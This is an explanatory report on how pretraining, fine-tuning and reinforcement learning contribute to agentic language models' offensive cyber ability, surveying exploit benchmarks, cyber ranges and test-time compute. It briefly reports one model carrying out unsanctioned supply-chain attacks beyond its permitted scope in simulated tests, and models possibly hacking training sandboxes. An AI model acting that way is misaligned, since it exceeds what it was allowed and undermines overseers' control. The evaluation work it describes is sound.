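# Which training stages produce offensive cyber capability in agentic language models

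## How agentic models are trained and how their hacking ability is measured

A language model is a program that predicts text. It becomes an agentic model, or agent, when a developer connects it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it work in a loop (issue a command, read the result, choose the next command). Over 2025 and 2026, agents became able to find flaws in software, write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and break into simulated company networks without human help. These abilities, called offensive cyber capability, come from training, which has several stages. A company that wants to limit them or notice them early needs to know which stage to watch.

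### The training stages

Imagine one model and follow it from the start, when its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) are still random.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The developer trains the model on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from web pages, books and code repositories. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The learning signal is very dense because every token supplies a correction. The text normally includes security manuals, vulnerability databases and public records of how programmers fixed bugs. After this stage the model can complete a function or explain a common type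 of flaw. But it only continues documents, so given a command line, it may well write a command and then make up the output too, because terminal logs in its training text contain both.

Mid-training keeps the same loss and changes the data. The developer continues training on a selected mix with more code, more mathematics, longer documents, and perhaps security text or records of tool use. The model gets better in those fields and can often take in more text at once. It still only continues documents. (Developers draw the line between pretraining and mid-training in different places, and some don't draw it at all.)

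Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next and begins post-training. Developers train the model on example requests with good answers, or on whole example runs in which a person or a stronger model carries out a task with tools. They use the same next-token loss as before, but usually apply it only to the text the model itself should produce. After SFT, the model follows instructions, and it stops after a command to wait for the real output. It is weak at anything the examples don't show. If the demonstrations all go smoothly, for instance, the model has had little practice at recovering from a mistake.

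In agentic reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. It gets a task and a working environment, such as a broken program and a command line, and makes several attempts. A program checks each result. This automatic check provides the "verifiable rewards" in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. In one common family of methods, the training program makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely in proportion to that 0.75, and the tokens of the failures a little less likely. If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

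That signal carries much less information than the one in pretraining, because an attempt of a hundred thousand tokens may yield a single number. But that number measures whether the model completed the task, which next-token prediction does not. After this stage the model can follow a plan over hundreds of steps, check its own work and try something else when a command fails. These skills help an attacker even if none of the training tasks involve security, because finding a bug to fix it takes many of the same steps as finding it to exploit it.

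Developers also use post-training to teach models to refuse harmful requests, which complicates the measurement of what they can do.

### From puzzles to networks

The simplest common test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained puzzle in which the solver must recover a hidden string from a target system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, grades its CTFs from non-expert to expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert tasks.

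For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at the research organisation RAND reused a set of CTFs that they had earlier given to human participants. Those participants had 2025 chatbots to help them and up to eight hours, and almost never solved the harder ones. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The models had improved between the two studies, and the researchers had also switched from a chat window to an agent with tools, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. They concluded that CTFs may be close to saturation, the point where scores are too high to distinguish between models. Another limitation is that even expert CTFs test specific skills in isolation, as AISI notes, and the solver knows from the start that a solution exists.

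A harder kind of test uses real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent gets a project's code and a text description of a vulnerability, and must write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. This is closer to the daily work of security researchers. The work on CyberGym also led to the discovery of 34 zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about.

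In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that a proof of concept shows that an attacker could reach a bug, but not whether the attacker could do any harm with it. They ran Anthropic's models on two tests of the ability to exploit bugs. One of them, ExploitBench, covers 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and splits exploit development into 16 separately checked capabilities, the highest of which is running code of the attacker's choice. Every model they tested could trigger the flaws, but only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onward made any further progress, and Mythos Preview reached the highest capability on 21 of the 41. Models that perform similarly on a reproduction test can therefore differ widely in their ability to develop exploits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon achieved a perfect score, according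 to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

ExploitGym, the other test, is broader, with 898 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. Mythos Preview broke in through the intended vulnerability on 157 tasks within the two-hour limit. It captured the flag on 226 tasks, including those where it found another way in. Both tests give the agent a known vulnerability, so neither measures the ability to find one. The baseline ExploitGym runs also had the usual security mitigations turned off.

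Testing on old, patched flaws also makes it harder to study training stages. The pretraining text may well explain those flaws, so a high score can reflect memory as well as skill. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in an updated version of SCONE-bench, which tests models on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). They kept only the 12 exploits that came to light after every tested model's knowledge cutoff. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, which memory of those incidents can't explain.

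Cyber ranges combine the steps of an attack into one task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes AISI's range The Last Ones, in which an agent must steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, which evaluators group into 9 milestones. The agent has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and keep track of its progress over a long run. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

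Most ranges are easier to attack than real networks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) criticises existing ranges for their small networks and fixed attack paths. In The Last Ones, nobody defends the network and a model isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms, so the test could miss a weakness in avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on short single-skill challenges. The average success rate rose from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion, the skill of going unnoticed.

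### Zero Energy

AISI built its hardest range, Zero Energy, to address some of these complaints. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network whose designers worked through the likely threats, had the security design reviewed, and planted no route to compromise, so a model has to find its own. AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

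AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, after an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth run short. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

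The test conditions limit what can be concluded from this result. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result reflects the models' ability and is only weak evidence of what a member of the public could get the released product to do. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. It was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI treats the runs as starting from an assumed foothold, so they provide good evidence about moving through a hardened network and weaker evidence about getting into one from outside.

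One way for a model to reach "Critical", the top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety framework, is to devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI says the results on Zero Energy support that rating for both Astra models. In its own tests, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. These findings are compatible if Zero Energy is less than fully hardened, which seems likely because nobody was defending the network.

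### Time horizons

AISI uses time horizons to measure trends in capability, because success rates on different tests can't be combined into a trend. Time horizons put tasks on a common scale based on how long a human expert would need. The evaluators run a model on many tasks of different lengths, measure how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and estimate the length at which it still succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an estimate of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

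The institute then fits an exponential curve through the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

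The 4.7-month figure does not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Measurements are less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and few of those have a timed human baseline. Across the whole suite, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the suite cannot measure how far the model's time horizon extends beyond them.

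AISI chose a window starting in late 2024 to measure a rate of progress, so the starting date is weak evidence about the effects of training. In late 2024, developers released the first reasoning models, which they had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. But pretraining, mid-training data, the tools around the models and the amount of text a model could usefully produce during a test also changed over those months.

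### What the model spends during the test

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, and evaluators usually count it in tokens. AISI stops the model at 2.5 million tokens per task in the suite it uses to calculate time horizons, but allows up to 100 million in its ranges. AISI keeps the cap low in the suite because without it, the latest models succeed too often to calculate a horizon. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without the cap, and with no change in its training, it solved the sixth every time.

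AISI found this across its suite of narrow cyber tasks, about 8% of which models solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. On the ranges, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute a model spends, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. AISI saw no plateau. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reports that performance stops improving past some number of tokens in every release period. But that number grows from one period to the next, and recent models may not have reached their limit on long attack tasks by 100 million tokens.

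MIRI also estimates that making up for a 10-fold cut in training compute takes about 25 times (10^1.4) as much test-time compute. At that rate, going from 2.5 million tokens to 100 million, a 40-fold increase (10^1.6), is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(1.6/1.4), or roughly 14. This figure is only a rough guide, because the rate is an average and MIRI finds that the substitution works unevenly across tasks, but it gives a sense of how misleading a comparison can be if two models had different token budgets.

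Giving every model the same token budget only partly solves the problem, because models differ in what they can do with a long run. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, according to The Decoder's report on AISI's work, and extra tokens help most on tasks where an agent can check its own progress, such as running code or testing an exploit. An old model and a new one therefore look similar on a small budget, but the gap between them widens as the budget grows. For this reason, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, urges evaluators to use large budgets for recent models.

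Agentic reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause of that growing gap, since it gives a model practice at long runs. Pretraining is another possible cause, because MIRI found that larger models gain more per token on long, hard tasks.

Zero Energy has the same ambiguity. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, but AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The two Astra models both scored 100%, but they differed in cost. According to Constantin, the median solve took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. Evaluators can also spend more by running extra attempts, which they account for with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds.

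### Ability and inclination

All of these tests are meant to measure capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. A model that can break into a network may never do so unless told to, and a much weaker model may keep attempting things it can't do.

Tests can confuse a model's skill with its willingness to use it. A model with strong refusal training can score zero on an exploit test despite having all the skill it needs, which is why AISI turned the safeguards off for Zero Energy. Good elicitation (prompts, tools, extra attempts or light training that bring out what a model can already do) serves the same purpose. A score can also be too high if a model reaches the flag by a route the designers didn't intend. The 69 ExploitGym tasks that separate Mythos Preview's two totals took skill, but the model didn't complete them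 as set.

Measuring propensity requires a different design from measuring capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether the model would attack targets outside the permitted scope while completing an ordinary cyber evaluation. Another language model simulated the whole environment, so no action touched a real system. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It is also a more capable hacker than either, but nobody could have inferred its higher propensity from its higher capability. A training stage might raise one without changing the other.

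### Three meanings of "disproportionate"

People who suspect reinforcement learning often say that it raises hacking ability disproportionately. This can mean at least three things: that a unit of compute adds more hacking ability in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, that reinforcement learning produces most of the improvement in hacking ability from one release to the next, or that reinforcement learning improves hacking more than it improves other skills.

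These can differ, even for a single model. In an example with invented numbers, a developer replaces an old release with a new one, spending 90 more units of compute on pretraining than last time and 10 more on reinforcement learning. During development, it also tests a model with the new pretraining and the old reinforcement learning.

| Invented scores, out of 100 | Hacking test | Programming test |
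|---|---|---|
| Old release | 20 | 40 |
| New pretraining, old reinforcement learning | 44 | 64 |
| New release (both new) | 60 | 80 |

Whether reinforcement learning contributes more to hacking ability than pretraining depends on the measure. Reinforcement learning added 16 points to the hacking score for 10 units of compute, or 1.6 points per unit, while pretraining added 24 points for 90 units, or 0.27 per unit. But pretraining contributed more in total, with 24 of the released model's 40 points. Reinforcement learning did not improve hacking more than other skills, since it added 16 points to both tests.

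The comparison with other skills is the hardest to settle because the result depends on the scale. Reinforcement learning raised the hacking score by 36% and the programming score by 25% in relative terms, but it reduced programming failures by 44%, from 36 to 20, and hacking failures by 29%, from 56 to 40. Using a shared unit such as human working time avoids some of this problem. AISI compares its 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks with 4.2 months for software tasks, a figure it derived from results by METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons in software engineering. On those figures, hacking ability was not growing faster than programming ability up to February 2026. However, the figures cover progress from all causes, so they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

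The credit each stage gets also depends on which one the developer upgrades first, and this affects the calculations for both compute and releases. Suppose the developer also applies the new reinforcement learning to the old pretrained model, and the result scores 26 on the hacking test. The new reinforcement learning adds only 6 points here, compared with 16 on the stronger model. A real model could behave this way because, as explained earlier, a model learns nothing when all its attempts fail, and a weaker model fails more often. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for 15% of the 40-point improvement if it is upgraded first and 40% if it is upgraded second. Its advantage over pretraining per unit of compute is 1.6 times in the first case and about six times in the second. Ten of the 40 points come only from combining the two upgrades. Someone who can test only the two released models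 will see scores of 20 and 60, and can't work out any of this from them.

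## The competing explanations: targeted reinforcement learning, general improvement, or scale

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, outsiders could compare its scores with those of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but they had to guess what had changed between the two because Anthropic publishes little about how it trains its models. Some suspected that the company had begun to use reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. Anthropic attributed the hacking ability to improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Others suggested that it came from the size of the pretrained model.

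### The jump in exploit development

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported the figures that started the argument. Opus 4.6 had found a number of flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has since patched. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, then had models try to turn those flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, an intermediate step. (These exploits worked against the engine running on its own. An attack on the full browser would also have to get past its other defences.)

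Their other comparison used about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that continuously tests open-source software. Each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded the worst crash it caused on five tiers, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 combined and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

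Low-tier crashes a little more than doubled, while complete takeovers went from none to ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against conflating finding a flaw with developing an exploit for it. Any explanation of the jump has to account for a moderate gain in finding flaws and a very large gain in exploiting them.

The jump may also look more sudden than it was. In a comment reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Scott Alexander pointed out that scores on Cybench, a set of CTF tasks, had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and that steady progress looks like a leap on any test that counts only tasks above some level of difficulty. Success rates on exploits can jump this way because exploits take many steps. If a model must get ten steps right to complete an exploit, and gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes 0.6% of its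 exploits (0.6^10). At 95% per step, it completes 60%. A model can therefore go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding by becoming more reliable at steps it already got right on most attempts. Mowshowitz accepts the general point but thinks the underlying ability also rose by more than people expected.

### The case for targeted reinforcement learning

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in April 2026 that most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on hacking itself. Millidge had no inside information and called the argument highly speculative.

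Millidge's argument starts from the pattern of Mythos Preview's scores, which improved enormously in hacking, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. In Millidge's experience, a larger pretrained model brings broad, modest gains at exponentially rising cost, so scale would not produce this pattern. When a model suddenly gets much better at one skill, it is usually because the developer has built tasks for that skill and trained the model on them with RLVR. Competition mathematics and programming had improved this way, followed by agentic coding in 2025. Millidge concluded that Mythos Preview was probably the first model Anthropic had seriously trained this way for hacking.

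Hacking suits this kind of training. Checking whether an attack worked is much easier than carrying one out, so a program can give the reward. Such checks can be reliable. Carlini and colleagues, writing about testing rather than training, report that automatic tools separate real memory errors from imagined ones, and that all 112 bug reports that Opus 4.6 sent to Mozilla were genuine. Practice material is also plentiful, because open-source software is varied and free to download.

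The remaining requirement is that the model sometimes succeeds, so that it has successes to learn from. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^8. That is 0.8% for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 8% for once in a hundred and 57% for once in ten. Millidge argued that Anthropic's earlier training on software engineering had already made its models succeed often enough to learn. Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits fit that argument because they show that its success rate was very low but not zero.

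Millidge argued that models have a great deal of unused capacity and that RLVR is very good at bringing it out, so even small models can reach levels that once took more than a trillion parameters. On this view, other developers lacked the tasks, example runs and infrastructure for this training, none of which depends on having a pretrained model as large as Mythos Preview. Millidge therefore expected that existing open base models, whose weights anyone can download, could reach similar hacking ability with similar training, and that this would probably happen within a year, by April 2027. Either part of this prediction could be right without the other. Existing base models might be good enough even if nobody gives them the training in time, and an open model might catch up by the deadline only because its developer built a much larger base model.

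OpenAI had already said in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) that this coding model was its first "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". This makes Millidge's guess about Anthropic more plausible, but OpenAI's scores don't show the spike we would expect if the argument were right. Between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, the score on OpenAI's capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks rose from 67.4% to 77.6%. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 64.0% to 77.3%, and the score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer by sight, rose from 38.2% to 64.7%. CTF tasks measure more than the ability to identify vulnerabilities, so the training may have improved that ability more than the CTF scores show. OpenAI also did not say whether "directly trained" meant reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on examples or more security text.

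Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small team worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws, patching them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. It reports that Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, a more expensive model only two months older, in many security skills. On Cybench, Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per task than Opus 4.1 did with ten. The targeted work seems to have made up for a good deal of model size, although Sonnet 4.5 had other improvements too.

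### The case for general improvement

Carlini and colleagues wrote in their announcement that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said make the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

Their description of how the model works makes this easier to believe. They give it a program and essentially ask it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, adds debugging output where needed, and writes a report. A programmer debugging an ordinary crash does nearly all of this. The model also found previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD, so it was not just repeating answers from its pretraining text.

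General improvement can also explain why exploitation grew faster than flaw-finding. If exploits take more steps, a model that becomes somewhat more reliable at every kind of step will improve most on exploits, as in the ten-step example, even without practice at hacking.

Anthropic provided much stronger evidence in July 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company intentionally avoided training either Claude Opus 5 or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. Any improvement between the two should therefore have come from something else. The Opus 5 *System Card* (2026) compares both models with Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, with safeguards off.

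| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a basic crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: exploits running the attacker's code | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

(The OSS-Fuzz test here uses about 830 entry points where a crash is known to be possible, so its results aren't comparable with those from April. CyScenarioBench is Irregular's test of planning and carrying out attacks with several stages.)

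The number of working Firefox exploits rose sixfold, and the number of full exploits on ExploitBench rose almost fiftyfold, without deliberate training on hacking. This makes it hard to argue that a large jump in exploit development must come from training on hacking tasks. AISI tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts.

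But the last column fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation. Opus 5 is excellent at programming, and it beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, one of the software engineering tests Anthropic uses. If exploit development followed from programming and autonomy alone, Opus 5 should have been about as good at it as Mythos 5. The two models reached at least register control in similar shares of their Firefox attempts, 87% for Opus 5 and 90% for Mythos 5. Of the attempts that got that far, 60% of Opus 5's led to a working exploit, compared with 98% of Mythos 5's and 13% of Opus 4.8's. The gap remained in September, when Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests.

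Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness at cyber offence "in part" to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. That would mean Mythos 5 had such training, or at least more of it, which would support Millidge. But Mythos 5 may also be a larger model, in which case the gap between the two models would be evidence that scale matters.

### The case for a larger pretrained model

Mowshowitz, the clearest advocate of the scale explanation, argued in April that Mythos Preview's abilities were roughly what one would expect from the time that had passed plus a larger model, but that "the ability to increase size is effectively a trend break". On this account, Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully, and the hacking ability was one of the results.

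The argument relies on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. Earlier Claude models had followed a clear trend on it, and Mythos Preview rose above that trend. If the model improved across a wide range of tests, its hacking scores look less like an isolated jump, which weakens Millidge's starting point. But Mowshowitz also reports a comparison by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos Preview did not speed up progress across the industry, because Claude models had been well below OpenAI's on the index and were now slightly ahead. He also quotes the critic Gary Marcus, who noted that the model was no better at biology than the previous one and took this as a sign that Anthropic had tuned it to particular things.

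Even a clear break in the trend would not isolate the effect of model size, because Anthropic changed other things between releases. The company attributed the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, but kept the details confidential.

There are good reasons to expect size to help. A larger model can retain more of what it reads in pretraining, including obscure details of browsers and operating systems that an exploit may depend on. It can also get more out of reinforcement learning, because it starts with more successes to learn from. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that skills missing from smaller models appear in larger ones without necessarily being a target of training. It described Claude's ability to find and exploit flaws in CTF tasks as one of the "byproducts" of building generally useful assistants. Millidge, too, thought Mythos Preview was probably much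 larger than its predecessors, at 10 to 20 trillion parameters, and disputed only how much of the hacking ability this explained.

Anthropic's other models give some indirect evidence, although the company doesn't publish their sizes and price is only a loose guide. Anthropic did not target hacking in Claude Sonnet 5 either. That model belongs to a cheaper line and came out about a month before Opus 5. It produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and completed 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. Size is a natural explanation for the gap between it and Opus 5. But Opus 5 costs the same per token as Opus 4.8, which suggests that they are similar in size, and the gains between them were very large. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so size may well matter more in that comparison.

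How much size matters also affects forecasts of when open models will catch up. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, considered what it takes to build and deploy a model on the scale of Mythos. Mowshowitz guessed that open models would need one to two years to reach similar, perhaps somewhat inferior, abilities. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, gave them about six months in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. But he was talking about finding bugs, the skill on which Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 without targeted training. These forecasts overlap too much for the date when open models catch up to show, by itself, who was right about the cause. The size of the first open model to catch up, and what its developer trained it on, would be much more informative.

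### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Millidge's and Anthropic's explanations are both compatible with reinforcement learning having produced most of the hacking ability. They differ over whether some of the training tasks involved security. Anthropic credits skill at programming and working autonomously, which comes largely from reinforcement learning. Millidge also relies on that training, to make a model good enough to learn from hacking tasks at all.

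Even that difference may be small, depending on how one reads Anthropic's sentence about Mythos Preview. It could mean that the training contained no hacking tasks, or that Anthropic scaled up its usual mix of tasks, including some security work, without aiming for a model this good at exploits. The work on Sonnet 4.5 makes the second reading plausible. If Anthropic kept using what that team had built, Mythos Preview had practice at finding and patching flaws, and the company could still truthfully say it had not trained the model to exploit them. Its wording for Opus 5, that it "intentionally avoided" training on cyber tasks, is stronger, which is one reason to give the Opus 5 results more weight. *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that reinforcement learning may have rewarded hacking-like behaviour during tasks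 unrelated to hacking. A commenter replied that hacking takes roughly the same skills as programming anyway.

Anthropic's explanation is also compatible with a large role for pretraining, since better pretraining improves programming and reasoning too. It attributes hacking ability to general improvement in such skills, but doesn't specify which training stage produced that improvement. OpenAI has been no more specific about the source of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) traces the model's greater respect for restrictions to work on several stages, from pretraining to more careful grading in reinforcement learning, but offers no similar account of hacking.

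### Where the explanations conflict

One disagreement is whether later training adds ability or makes existing ability reliable. Millidge gives reinforcement learning most of the credit, but the idea of unused capacity implies that the pretrained model already contains much of what is needed. The Firefox results could fit this, since Opus 4.6 could already do the task, though very unreliably. The OSS-Fuzz results from April are harder to interpret because each model had only one run at each entry point, so a failure could mean that success was either unlikely or impossible. If reinforcement learning only adds reliability, evaluators could detect a dangerous skill before that stage by giving the model enough attempts, but no number of attempts would reveal abilities that reinforcement learning has yet to add. A model with a 1% success rate, for example, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least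 once in 100 attempts.

People also disagree about whether a model needs to train on hacking tasks at all. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 shows that a model can improve greatly without them, and finding flaws seems to need them least. It is still unclear whether a model needs them for the final part of exploit development, which Mythos 5 almost always completes and Opus 5 often doesn't. Researchers can study this without relying on a company's description of its own training data if they train open models on ordinary programming and test them on hacking.

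The effect of base model size is the hardest of these explanations for outsiders to test, because Mythos Preview was probably larger than Opus 4.6 and certainly had different later training. A clean test would give base models of several sizes the same later training, then repeat the comparison with different amounts of it, because size could help in two ways that lead to different forecasts. If a larger model mainly learns faster from reinforcement learning, a developer with a smaller model can catch up by doing more of it, and Millidge's prediction about existing open models is reasonable. If the larger model contains knowledge that the smaller one lacks, extra reinforcement learning will help much less, and open developers will have to train larger base models first.

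## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones reliable

A single-attempt score can't show whether reinforcement learning taught a model something new or made it more reliable at what it could already do. Most research on this question uses mathematics, where attempts take little compute and a program can check every answer. Most of it relies on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

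### What pass@k measures

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard way to estimate pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short problems with automatic checks. Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

For each problem, the evaluators run n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number of successes, c. They then calculate:

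pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. So the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all failed. A test's score is the average over its problems.

The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate c/n, underestimates pass@k on average. If a model succeeds in 2 of 200 attempts, this formula gives a pass@100 of 63%. The unbiased estimator gives 75%, because a random 100 of the 200 attempts would miss both successes about a quarter of the time.

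Researchers treat pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, as a measure of the limit of what a model can do when k is large. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% if the model has any chance of solving the problem in one attempt, and stays at zero otherwise. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time and one that solves it 50% of the time differ greatly at k = 1, but both score almost 100% at k = 256. So if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, the base model (here, the model just before reinforcement learning) should catch up as k grows. If the training adds abilities, some of the gap should remain.

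In practice, a model that "can't solve" a problem is one that solves it too rarely for anyone to notice. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every possible text some probability. The chance of a correct answer is therefore never exactly zero, and even 256 failures in a row show only that it is probably below about 1.2%. The result also depends on temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. For one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, so an evaluator who keeps the low setting will underestimate what the model can do with many tries.

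### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one of the experiments, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics and tested it on problems it had not practised:

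| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first-attempt score nearly tripled, but the number of problems the model could solve at all fell. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the same base model could solve 23. A version of it that another team had trained could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve.

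The researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand, because a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number through bad reasoning. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics, and for 5 of 6 in the competition. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is an unlikely explanation because the code has to pass a set of tests.

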